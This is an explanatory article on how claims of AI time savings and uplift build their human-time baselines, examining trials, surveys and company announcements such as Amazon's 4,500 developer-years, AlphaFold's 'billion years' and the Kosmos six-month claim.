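# How claims of AI speedup and uplift estimate the human time they compare against

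## What it means to say that AI saved time

Claims that AI makes work faster compare the time a task took with AI to the time a person would have needed for the same task without it. Such claims appear in company announcements, staff surveys, controlled trials and tests of AI models. A clock can record the time with AI. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the time without AI, which is called the human-time baseline.

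The baseline is a counterfactual, the time a task would have taken without AI. Someone who has just written a report with an AI model can't measure this by writing it again without one, because she already knows what the report should contain. Nobody observes both times for the same person on the same task, so every claim relies on a substitute for the missing time. This may be the worker's own guess, another person's time on the task, an average over similar tasks, or an estimate from an AI model.

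The time savings factor is the baseline divided by the time with AI. A task that takes 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it has a factor of 5. A factor of 1 means no change, and a factor below 1 means the work took longer with AI. Any error in the baseline changes the factor by the same proportion, so a baseline estimated at twice its true length doubles the factor.

### Converting between percentages and factors

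Researchers and companies state results in several forms, which can be converted to a speedup factor. If T₀ is the time a task takes without AI and T₁ the time with it, the factor is T₀/T₁. If AI cuts the time by a fraction p, the factor is 1/(1 − p), and if it increases the time by a fraction q, the factor is 1/(1 + q). If output over the same hours rises by a fraction g, the factor is 1 + g.

| Result as stated | Time with AI for a 10-hour task | Time savings factor |
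|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 11.9 hours | 0.84 |
| No change | 10 hours | 1 |
| 20% less time | 8 hours | 1.25 |
| 50% more work in the same time | 6.7 hours | 1.5 |
| 50% less time | 5 hours | 2 |
| 80% less time | 2 hours | 5 |
| 90% less time | 1 hour | 10 |

The 19% comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The 80% is the typical saving that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated from chat transcripts.

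When the percentage of time saved is high, a small difference in it means a large difference in how many times faster the work was done. Suppose a worker finishes a job in one hour and remembers that it used to take ten, when it actually took five. She reports a saving of 90% instead of 80%, but her factor is 10 instead of 5. The word "speedup" is also ambiguous, because it strictly describes a rate of work but many studies use it for a change in time. Becker and colleagues say in a footnote that they use it loosely in this way. A "50% speedup" could mean a factor of 1.5 (a 50% higher rate) or 2 (50% less time).

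The measured effect of AI also depends on how the times are averaged. If AI lengthens one task from 10 minutes to 20 and shortens another from 100 minutes to 50, total time falls by 36%, but the average of the two percentage changes is an increase of 25%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two time ratios and takes the square root, shows no change. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed METR's trial data and found a slowdown of 19% using the geometric mean and 24% using total hours. The total-hours figure was 34% before correcting for longer tasks that had landed in the AI group by chance. Lijo prefers total hours because a manager who asks how much time a tool saves usually means hours. There is reason to prefer the geometric mean in a study of typical tasks, but in either case readers need to know which measure produced the headline figure.

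### Choices inside the baseline

An estimate of time saved can depend heavily on whose time it is compared against. In an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR compared how long fixes to one of its own code repositories took the staff who maintained the code and outside contractors who knew programming but not the project. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Across the fixes that both groups attempted, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long, often because they did not know the tools in use. If an AI model made that first fix with ten minutes of human attention, its speedup factor would be 0.5 against the maintainer and about 8 against the contractor. The maintainer's time is the right baseline for a project that has a maintainer free to do the work, while the contractor's time is closer for an organisation that would have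 had to hire someone new to the project.

Researchers must decide which tools a person working "without AI" may still use. Becker and colleagues ruled out generative AI, including code autocompletion built on language models, but allowed search engines, even though some of them use AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of this kind and found wide variation. Some studies restricted the comparison group to basic internet search, while others provided human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocompletion before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so any gain from Copilot is a gain over some earlier tool. A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a common unit, an hour of work by an unassisted engineer of 2022. Fixing the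 date would make results from different years comparable, but each year the baseline would differ more from how people would work if AI were switched off.

A time saving also means little without a standard for when the work is finished. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, a factor of 2.6. The other accepts the draft after reading it and finishes in six minutes, a factor of 15, but leaves both errors in. Lijo suggests that studies report how long an error can take to fix before the tool stops being worthwhile, which is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall as long as each error takes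 less than 600 minutes to fix later. Poor quality can also distort the human baseline. One of METR's contractors spent 113 minutes on a fix that still needed changes before it could be merged, so 113 minutes is too short a baseline for finished work. Where AI improves the result, comparing hours alone misses part of the gain.

Active time is the time a person spends working on a task, while elapsed time also includes waiting. An engineer at Anthropic (2025) described a "couple week process" of building, scheduling meetings and iterating that had become a working session of a couple of hours. Measured in working days, the speedup is about 40-fold. But much of those two weeks was presumably spent waiting for meetings while the engineer did other things, so comparing active hours would give a far smaller number. Elapsed time is a legitimate measure for someone who needs the result soon, but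 it is a mistake to compare elapsed time without AI to active time with it.

How much review and failed attempts can weigh is clearest in the speed estimates of Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI built to test its models and others. The experts who supplied the tasks estimated how long each had taken them, and other professionals checked the estimates; the average was 404 minutes. GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, so simple division gives a factor of 90. The researchers then added 109 minutes for an expert to review the draft. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the human one 39% of the time, and in the other 61% of cases the calculation has the expert do the whole task again:

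404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12

If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the factor is 1.39. For the older GPT-4o, whose drafts won 12.5% of the time, the factor drops from 327 to 0.87 with one attempt and to 0.46 with repeated attempts.

These lower figures tend to understate the gain. They assume every losing draft is redone in full, although graders most often described GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but weaker than the human version. They also leave out the review that a human professional's work would normally get. Lijo recalculated the one-attempt case under the opposite assumption, that fixing a losing draft takes no time, and got an upper limit of 3.56. On those tasks, GPT-5 made a reviewed workflow between 1.1 and 3.6 times as fast, which is far below 90 times.

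For most of the tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR based its estimates of human time on 286 successful attempts out of about 460. It left out attempts that failed or had other problems. Its researchers acknowledged that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, and AI models less capable.

Without AI, a task might not have been done at all. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, 132 of the company's engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have happened. They gave examples such as interactive dashboards and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. The figure is rough because the questionnaire offered answers only in bands of 20 percentage points. AI saves no hours on such work, because the person would have spent no time on it otherwise, however long it would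 have taken. The work may still be valuable, but its value is separate from the hours it would have taken.

### One task under several baselines

An invented example shows how much these choices can change the speedup factor. The treasurer of a small charity has to match a year of donations against the bank statements. Working with an AI model, she spends 15 minutes writing instructions and 45 minutes checking and correcting the result, for a total of one hour of active time.

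| What would have happened without AI | Active time | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague reuses the template from last year | 45 minutes | 0.75 |
| The treasurer checks only the large gifts | 1 hour | 1 |
| An experienced bookkeeper does it in a spreadsheet | 2 hours | 2 |
| The bookkeeper does it and a second person reviews it | 3 hours | 3 |
| The treasurer does it herself, with a search engine | 5 hours | 5 |
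| A new volunteer first has to learn spreadsheet formulas | 10 hours | 10 |

Each row is defensible. Using the AI took the charity a quarter of an hour longer if the colleague with the template was free that afternoon, but saved nine hours if the volunteer would otherwise have done the job. The factor of 1 in the second row does not reflect an improvement in quality, since the treasurer got a full check instead of a partial one.

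The time with AI also depends on what is counted. Counting only the 15 minutes of instructions multiplies every factor by four, so the table runs from 3 to 40. If she had also lost half an hour that morning to a failed AI attempt, adding it to the full hour would give 90 minutes and a range of 0.5 to 6.7. If the charity would otherwise have skipped the exercise, as many small charities might, it saved no time, but spent an hour to get a reconciled set of accounts.

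### Three measures of uplift

The treasurer's table covers a single task. Over a working week, people also change which tasks they do, because AI makes some of them quick. This task substitution means that "how much did AI help?" has more than one answer, even if every task is timed perfectly.

METR separated three answers in a note of May 2026. The word for all of them is uplift, the change in what people can do, or how fast, that is due to AI access. Uplift on old tasks is the factor by which AI cuts the time needed for the mix of tasks people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is the same factor for the mix they choose once they have it. Uplift in value is the factor by which the worth of their output rises after they have rearranged their work. Under certain assumptions the three always fall in the same order:

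uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes) that take an hour each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

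The old mix, four documents and four pull requests, took 8 hours before AI and would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours with it, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new mix takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 hours without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. METR assumes that the value of the output is √(documents × pull requests), a simple rule that gives a higher value to having some of both. By that rule, value rises 41%, from 4 to about 5.66.

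The measures differ more when the time needed for one task changes more. Suppose a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one hour now, while a document still takes one hour. The engineer again splits the day equally between the two, and goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each. Uplift is now +67% (a factor of 1.67) on old tasks, +124% (2.24) in value, and +200% (3) on new tasks. Three analysts with the same perfect records could each report a different one of these figures.

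The reasoning behind the order is short. In the first example the engineer with AI could finish the old mix in six hours and use the two left over to make a third more of everything. That option gives +33%. If the engineer prefers another mix, it must be worth at least as much, so the gain in value cannot be lower. For the upper limit, imagine the engineer without AI but with a twelve-hour day, just enough to produce the new mix. At the old time costs some other mix may be worth more, so matching the value of the new mix takes twelve hours at most. (By the square-root rule it takes about 11.3.)

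In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the result by treating the time a task takes as its price. Statisticians who track the cost of living face the same problem when prices fall and shoppers change what they buy. A Laspeyres index prices the old basket and a Paasche index prices the new one. The economist Konüs showed in the 1920s that the true change in the cost of living lies between the two. Cunningham and Whitfill's proof assumes that AI makes no task slower, that the person divides a fixed amount of time to get the most value from it, and that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value.

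These conditions don't hold in real offices. People allocate their time according to the speedup they think they get, which may differ from the real one, and they may spend hours on AI now because they expect to get better at it. METR warns that such effects can reverse the order. Suppose the engineer in the first example believes that AI speeds up pull requests and so moves two hours a day into them, but AI actually lengthens each one from 60 minutes to 75. The speedup factor is then 0.89 on old tasks and 0.85 on new ones, and the value of the output falls to 0.77 of what it was, which is lower than both.

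The overall value of a fast tool depends on how willing people are to swap one task for another. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) works through three cases in which AI makes someone five times faster (a time savings factor of 5) at tasks that used to fill a tenth of the day. If those tasks are useful only in fixed proportion to the rest of the job, total output rises by 8.7%. If the person keeps spending a tenth of the day on them, it rises by 17.5%. If those tasks can entirely replace the other work, the person spends the whole day on them and output rises by 400%.

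The speedup on new tasks overstates the gain in value most for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. The name comes from Cunningham's comparison with a Cadillac that suddenly costs no more than a Toyota: the buyer is better off, but by less than the old difference in price. In the same draft, Cunningham gives an example from his own working day. Five minutes of literature review with ChatGPT might replace eight hours of reading, a factor of roughly 100, which on paper turns an eight-hour day into sixteen hours of work. But without ChatGPT, most of that reading would not have happened. Cunningham and Whitfill also describe how one of them began building personal apps when a Claude model became able to produce a working one from a single request. The apps would once have taken months, and he had built essentially none. They take that as evidence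 that the apps were worth little relative to the time they used to require.

An app that would have taken 200 hours to build, and that nobody built, was worth less than 200 hours of other work, but it could have been worth 150 hours or two. If it was worth 150, getting it in ten minutes with AI is a very large gain, and a measure based on the tasks people did before would miss all of it. Cunningham uses the example of a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99% to show that a measure based on new purchases can overstate the gain. Judged by old purchases, someone who never bought gold seems to gain nothing. If the same person then starts spending 1% of their income on gold, everything they now buy would have cost about twice that income at the old prices. The actual gain is between nothing and a doubling, and estimating it requires knowing what people would choose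 at prices in between.

### How trials estimate the missing time

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to a group with AI access or to a control group without it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill, motivation and task difficulty, so the control group's average time can be used to estimate how long the other group would have taken without AI. Becker and colleagues assigned individual tasks after the developers had listed them, so that AI could not change what counted as a task.

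Randomisation lets researchers estimate the average time AI saved, but not the time it saved on any one task, because each task is done only once, either with AI or without it. Lijo calculated from METR's data that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. METR's estimate of a 19% slowdown had an interval of about 2% to 39%. The interval reflects random variation in which people and tasks were included in the study. It does not widen when the baseline is wrong, so a survey of thousands of people who all overestimate how long their work used to take can produce a narrow interval around a wrong number.

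Without random assignment, the main danger is a selection effect, which distorts the estimate because the people or tasks studied differ systematically from those left out. METR notes that people are more likely to use Claude on tasks where it speeds them up more, so a sample of Claude conversations overstates the gain on work in general. Selection can also hide a gain when someone turns to AI only after getting stuck, because their AI-assisted tasks will take a long time and the tool will look slow.

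The word "baseline" has two meanings in this literature. According to the glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some researchers mean a control group and others mean a measurement of the same people before they had AI. The two are not interchangeable, because people gain experience and their teams and projects change between measurements. A before-and-after comparison includes the effects of those changes in its estimate of AI's effect.

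### Two uses of the word "uplift"

Productivity researchers use "uplift" for faster or better work, while misuse researchers use it for an increase in someone's ability to do harm with AI access, for example with biological or chemical weapons. The methods overlap, and seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement or a decline, which can happen in either field.

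The numbers, however, often measure different things. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, has a table of earlier studies that includes an uplift of 2.53 for people working with Claude Opus 4 and one of 4.16 for novices using several models. These are ratios of scores or accuracy with AI to those without it, so a novice who gets four times as many answers right with AI may have taken just as long as without it, or longer.

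## Company case studies and headline claims of years saved

Announcements of hours, months or years saved usually rest on one of two calculations. In the first, a company counts the units of work an AI system completed, such as software upgrades or papers read, and multiplies the count by an assumed human time for each:

human time replaced = number of units × human time per unit

One calculation multiplies a count of units by the time per unit. Computer logs can supply an exact count, but the time per unit is often a rough guess. The other calculation compares a finished AI project with an earlier plan for doing the same work by hand.

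### Amazon's 4,500 developer-years

In August 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company's AI coding assistant, Amazon Q, had cut the average time to upgrade an application to Java 17 from 50 developer-days to a few hours. He put the total saving at 4,500 developer-years.

*Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone*, a post by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes the method. Amazon counted the dependencies (pieces of outside code that an application relies on) it had migrated and assumed that each typically takes a developer "a day or more". It had upgraded tens of thousands of applications, many with dozens of dependencies. Those figures are consistent with the total of 4,500 developer-years, which at 250 working days a year is 1.125 million developer-days, or 22,500 applications at 50 days each. The 50 days therefore probably reflect about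 50 dependencies at a day each. AWS called the estimate conservative but mentioned no timed manual upgrades.

Four months earlier, in April 2024, Amazon had published much shorter times. It said that a team of five had upgraded more than 1,000 applications in two days, and that many of these would previously have taken "a couple of days" each. In the same announcement, the technology chief of Novacomp, an IT services firm, said that an expert would need over two weeks to upgrade one of its projects by hand. The longest of the three estimates is 25 times the shortest, though all three may be accurate, since the April team could have started with easy applications.

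Jassy's post, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, also said Amazon had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months. Doing 4,500 developer-years of work in six months would take 9,000 developers working full time. Amazon is unlikely to have assigned that many people to a job that Jassy said teams have "dreaded or put off", so without AI, many of the upgrades would have happened later or not at all.

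### Recomputing the Amazon figure

The table below recalculates the saving for 22,500 applications, using the three manual times that Amazon and Novacomp gave and allowing for developers' time with the AI. It counts Jassy's "few hours" as half a day per application for running and reviewing the upgrade. He reported that developers shipped 79% of the automatically generated code reviews without changes, so the calculation adds a day of repairs for each of the other 21% of applications. That makes an average of 0.71 days per application, or 64 developer-years in total. The last two rows assume that developers would otherwise have upgraded 50% of the applications by hand. The day of repairs and the 50% share are illustrative.

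| Developer-years saved | 50 days each | 10 days each | 2 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications, ignoring time with AI | 4,500 | 900 | 180 |
| All applications, minus review and repairs | 4,436 | 836 | 116 |
| Half of the applications, ignoring time with AI | 2,250 | 450 | 90 |
| Half of the applications, minus review and repairs for all of them | 2,186 | 386 | 26 |

The result depends most on how long a manual upgrade takes. If it takes 50 days, review and repairs remove about 1% of the saving, and the time savings factor for one application is 70. If it takes two days, they remove over a third, and the factor is 2.8. In the two-day case, Amazon would have spent more hours than it saved if developers would otherwise have done fewer than about 36% of the upgrades by hand.

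The estimate of 26 developer-years in the bottom corner is no more reliable than the 4,500. Large applications may well take 50 days or longer, and the allowance for review may be too generous. Lijo applies a statistical rule to AI drafts: after about 300 audits in a row without a defect, one can be 95% confident that at most one draft in a hundred is faulty. A company with thousands of similar upgrades could audit a sample that size and review the rest lightly.

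AWS also credited the upgrades with saving $260 million a year, because the faster applications ran on fewer machines. A count of machines removed is firmer evidence than an assumed day per dependency. But for any one application, AI can mostly be credited with only one of the two savings, so claiming both in full counts some applications twice. AI saved developers' hours only on applications they would otherwise have upgraded by hand, and the company would have had that faster software anyway, perhaps later. On applications nobody would have upgraded, AI brought the faster software but saved no hours.

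### Scientific output converted into years

Google DeepMind has made the largest claims of this kind. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (2023), Merchant and Cubuk reported that the AI tool GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". Earlier computational methods had found 28,000 new materials in a decade, and at that rate 2.2 million would take about 786 years. These are years of output from a whole research field, so they can't be converted into anyone's working hours.

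The two counts also use different standards. The 28,000 earlier finds raised the number of known stable crystals from 20,000 to 48,000. By the announcement's final standard of stability, GNoME added about 380,000, which is 136 years of finds at the old rate. Even that figure assumes researchers would have kept up the previous decade's pace for more than a century, with no better computers or methods. Outside laboratories had made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is good evidence that the predictions are accurate, but they did that work without GNoME's help.

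DeepMind based its estimate of the time saved by AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, on the length of a PhD. According to VentureBeat's *A year ago, DeepMind's AlphaFold AI changed the shape of science*, DeepMind reasoned that finding one structure by experiment can take a whole PhD, and that AlphaFold had predicted over 200 million, potentially saving "up to 1 billion years of research". The total is consistent with five years per PhD. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, told the University of Cambridge that it was "kind of like a billion years of PhD time done in one year". By November 2025, Google DeepMind had reduced the figure to hundreds of millions of years for the same set of structures.

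The statement that solving a protein structure "can take" a PhD describes a hard case, but the calculation applies that time to every protein. No one would have solved 200 million structures in a laboratory. Hassabis put the number of researchers using AlphaFold at two million. If each would otherwise have spent five years solving one structure, the saving would be 10 million years, or 1% of the headline figure of one billion. Most would presumably have done without the structure or used a cruder prediction. AlphaFold gave biologists something they could not have had otherwise, and a total in years measures that poorly.

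### Kosmos and six months of research

Edison Scientific, a company spun out of the non-profit FutureHouse, sells an AI system called Kosmos. Given a dataset and a research objective, Kosmos alternates between data analysis and literature search for up to 12 hours. In November 2025 the company announced that one run does about six months of a scientist's work. It offered three pieces of evidence, two of them in the technical report *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025).

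One is a calculation from units. An average run reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses. Mitchener and colleagues assumed 15 minutes per paper, two hours per analysis and 174 working hours in a month:

(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 ≈ 4.1 months

The times per paper and per analysis are both assumptions. In *Kosmos*, the launch announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) defended the two hours per analysis as in line with METR's estimates of the length of software task that AI agents can complete. But those estimates measure what AI can do in software, not how long a biologist needs to analyse a dataset. Reading makes up more than half of the total, and a scientist with the same question would be unlikely to read 1,500 papers in full. If the scientist read 150 papers and did all 166 analyses, the total would be 2.1 months.

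The six-month figure comes from a survey of seven academic collaborators, whose answers averaged 6.14 months. Edison ran Kosmos on research objectives the collaborators had supplied, and they read the results. The company first asked them to recall a similar finding of their own and how long it had taken once they had the data. It then asked them to suppose that their lab had received the data on January 1, and to estimate how long it would take to "generate findings like those in the report" without AI, including time for reading, coming up with ideas and doing the analyses.

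Edison asked for elapsed calendar time and, in a separate question, how many full-time staff would be involved. Six calendar months is three months of work for one researcher working half-time, and a year of work for two people working full-time. Recalling an earlier project first may have given the collaborators a useful reference, or it may have biased their answers towards it. Mitchener and colleagues credit ten of the report's authors with evaluating Kosmos's output, so the estimates probably came from people with a stake in the result.

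The human time also includes discovering the answer. A lab that spends six months on a finding may spend five of them on ideas that fail, so the comparison is fair only if the time with AI includes failures too. Rodriques and Hinks write that Kosmos often goes down "rabbit holes" and that they often run it several times on the same objective. Scientists also did part of the discovering, because they chose the questions and prepared the data. In a study of neurons from Alzheimer's patients, they compared reports from two stages of the run, preferred the earlier one, and rewrote its titles and summaries by hand before Kosmos produced the final version.

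Reviewing the output also takes time. A typical report has three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each. Outside reviewers found 79.4% of a sample of 102 statements accurate. At that rate, a report with 100 claims would contain about 20 wrong ones, and the reader would not know which. If checking a claim took the two hours that Edison assumes for an analysis, checking all 100 would take 200 hours. The 707 hours in the calculation from units is about 3.5 times as long. Many checks would go faster, because Kosmos links each claim to its code or source.

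The third piece of evidence is the best. Kosmos reproduced three findings that scientists had already made, and Rodriques and Hinks report that the original work took about four months in each case. This figure comes from real projects, but they acknowledge that they don't know how much of that time the scientists spent on the finding. They also call human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect". Edison Scientific's later *Accelerating science at scale* is less careful and states plainly that Kosmos can do six months of research in a day.

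### OpenAI's weeks saved on Luna

When OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 Sol model in July 2026, it announced that Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. Post-training shapes a model's skills and behaviour after its initial training. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, say OpenAI advertised a saving of multiple weeks, and note that the 81-page system card, the technical document published with the model, does not mention Sol's part in the work. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), does not give a figure for weeks saved either. It gives statistics on how much staff use the model, which OpenAI acknowledges do not measure research progress on their own.

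The most specific estimate came afterwards from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* quotes him as saying the job would have taken "two staff researchers maybe an extra two weeks". That is two calendar weeks, or four person-weeks of work, and the "maybe" suggests that he was giving a judgement rather than working from recorded hours. Calculating the net saving would mean subtracting the time staff spent writing the prompt, supervising the run and dealing with any failed attempts.

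Liu also said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol adapted it to the smaller model and ran the job. The right baseline is therefore the time to adapt a known recipe, which is much shorter than the time to invent one. At the launch, another OpenAI researcher had compared the work to something a team of senior researchers might previously have done, which could suggest inventing a recipe. OpenAI's own records of making small versions of earlier models would be a better source for the baseline than either remark.

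Claims about research time also depend on whether the AI's result is as good as the human one. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had worked on for months. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They did all the engineering without help and wrote complete papers, but those researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Counting each paper as months of human work would still have led to a claim that the agents did months of research in six days.

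### Old plans as baselines

Customer case studies often take their baseline from a plan. In Anthropic's *Wiz migrates a 50,000-line codebase with Claude Code, achieving 2x performance gains*, a cloud security company moves 50,000 lines of code from Python to Go in about 20 hours. The baseline is an estimate of two to three months of specialised engineering. The speedup is between 17x and 26x if those are full-time months and the 20 hours are working time, or between 73x and 110x if both are elapsed time, including nights and weekends.

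The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days* reports a similar comparison, with a speedup of about 18 times. The 231 days were the original estimate for the project, and nobody carried out that plan to see how long the manual work would have taken. Planners commonly add a margin for problems and for waiting on other teams, and a team may quote a long schedule for a job it would rather avoid. Such padding inflates the speedup. Software projects also overrun their estimates, and if this one would have, the comparison understates the gain.

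A company can correct its time estimates if it has records of how long earlier projects took compared with their plans. If Salesforce's projects usually finished in 70% of the planned time, the 231-day estimate becomes 162 days and the speedup factor falls to 12. If they usually ran 50% over, the estimate becomes 347 days and the factor rises to 27. The correction works less well when managers give AI the projects with unusually long estimates, since some of those estimates are long only because they were too high.

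Some projects done with AI would never have been done manually. Anthropic describes customers of LG CNS, a Korean IT services company, whose modernisation projects "never get started" because of the cost, the schedule and the risk to quality. The planned schedule for such a project can help explain why nobody began it, but its hours are not time saved. The benefit is that an obsolete system is replaced, perhaps years earlier than it would otherwise have been.

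### Publication bias

Publication bias arises when striking results are more likely to be published than dull ones. A company that sells AI tools has little reason to publish a customer's 10% improvement, and the customer has little reason to advertise a failed project. Kirgis and colleagues describe the same problem with AI-written papers, where a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections.

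Choosing the best result for a case study can be enough to produce a large headline figure. Suppose 100 customers use a tool with a median speedup factor of 1.2, and about a third of them get either more than 1.8 times the median or less than the median divided by 1.8. If the factors follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios), the best of the 100 will typically be about 5. Even a truthful case study of that customer would be little evidence of how the other 99 did. When the baselines are estimates, picking the largest factor also tends to pick the customer with the most exaggerated baseline.

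A case study can lead with its most favourable figure. Anthropic reports that Caylent, a cloud consultancy, cut engineering hours by 90% on one database migration, a factor of 10. On four other projects, Caylent completed migrations "58% to 82% faster". That is a factor of 2.4 to 5.6 if it means 58% to 82% less time, but only 1.6 to 1.8 if it means a higher rate of work. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the first measures hours of labour and the others may measure calendar time, but the four other projects are still the better guide for a new customer.

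Companies also choose which calculation to publicise. Lijo notes that OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described AI models as "roughly 100x faster" than experts, although GPT-5's speedup in the accompanying paper was below 1.4x once the time for expert review and rework was included.

### What a single large result can prove

Even without an accurate baseline, a case study can show that AI can save a lot of time on at least one project, though it can't show how common such savings are. For Wiz to have saved no time, its engineers would have had to convert 2,500 lines an hour by hand, including testing, which is not believable. Even if the estimate of two to three months was five times too long, the speedup factor would still be between 3.5 and 5, provided that the 20 hours include all the human work.

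Some organisations can do better than an estimate because they have done the same kind of job many times. A consultancy that bills for migrations may have years of timesheets for projects of known size. Amazon had thousands of similar applications, so it could have chosen 100 at random, had developers upgrade them by hand, and used the average as its time per application. At 50 days each, that would have taken 20 developer-years, less than half a percent of the saving it claimed.

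## Surveys that ask people how much faster they work

Surveys ask many workers to estimate how long their own work would have taken without AI, whereas most company case studies rely on an estimate from one manager or team. The reported gains range from fourfold among technical staff at Anthropic to 26 minutes saved a day among British civil servants. Some of that range reflects differences in tools and jobs, and some comes from the wording of the question.

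### What a respondent has to imagine

Suppose a survey asks a programmer how long last month's work would have taken without AI. To answer properly, she has to recall everything she did, work out how she would have done each task by hand, and add up the hours. She must also decide whether "without AI" rules out every tool that contains AI or only her current coding agent, and whether to count tasks she would otherwise have skipped. Few people will do all this for one question on a long form. It is easier to think of a task where AI helped a lot and apply that speedup to the whole month.

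Someone answering such a survey also has to remember how fast they worked without AI. On average, respondents to a survey METR ran in early 2026 had been programming for 12 years and using AI to program for 19 months, so most had plenty of unaided work to remember. Programmers who learn the job with AI will have no unaided work to compare against.

Even with perfect recall, a respondent's answer depends on which question the survey asks. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose the website takes 4 hours of a 40-hour week, AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, and the website is worth as much to the employer as 8 hours of ordinary work. All of the following answers are then correct.

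| Question | Answer | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| How long would this week's tasks have taken without AI? | 36 + 120 = 156 hours | 3.9 |
| How long would equally valuable work have taken without AI? | 36 + 8 = 44 hours | 1.1 |
| What share of this week's value would you have produced without AI? | 40/44, or 91% | 1.1 |
| How much time did AI save on work you would have done anyway? | None | 1 |

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

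METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included 129 people from universities (counting PhD students), 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR found them mostly through GitHub, academic directories, X, its own staff and their professional contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among METR staff and their networks. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. Because so few people replied, those who finished the long questionnaire may well have had unusual experiences with AI or strong views on it, and the medians describe the respondents better than they describe programmers in general.

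METR asked one question about speed, meaning how much longer the respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was 3x. It also asked three questions about value, which it defined as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

- how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, equally skilled but without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement
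- what fraction of the value the respondent would have delivered without AI

The medians for these were between 1.4x and 2x. The same people answered all four questions, so differences between samples can't explain the gap between their answers about speed and value.

METR had expected speed to be higher because of task substitution, since the speed question is closest to uplift on new tasks, normally the highest of the three measures. It had expected many cases like the website and was surprised that the gap was not larger. One possible explanation is that some respondents gave much the same general impression of AI's usefulness whichever question they were answering.

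The answers to the value questions were also inconsistent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's value should also say that they would have delivered about half of that value in one month without AI. METR intended these two questions to be nearly equivalent, but found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers. It also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, since splitting work among several people has costs, but did not clearly find that. The difference between the medians for nearly equivalent questions gives a rough idea of how much wording alone can change the result, regardless of whether respondents' beliefs are true.

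Respondents also answered identically worded questions about their gain at other dates. The medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The rise is weaker evidence of a trend than three separate surveys would be, because respondents gave all three numbers in one sitting and presumably believed that the tools were improving. The 2025 median is close to the speedup that developers in METR's trial that year believed they had, which was about 40 percentage points too high. The survey respondents could have made the same error.

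To check data quality, METR gave respondents points for suspicious answers and removed anyone with more than five. Respondents got at least three points for saying that AI increased speed but reduced value, or the reverse, if the difference was large enough. They got one point for a twofold mismatch between their answers on months and on fraction of value. METR removed 10 of 359 people (3%). Most of its main results barely change with a stricter or looser cut-off, but the median for speed is sensitive to it.

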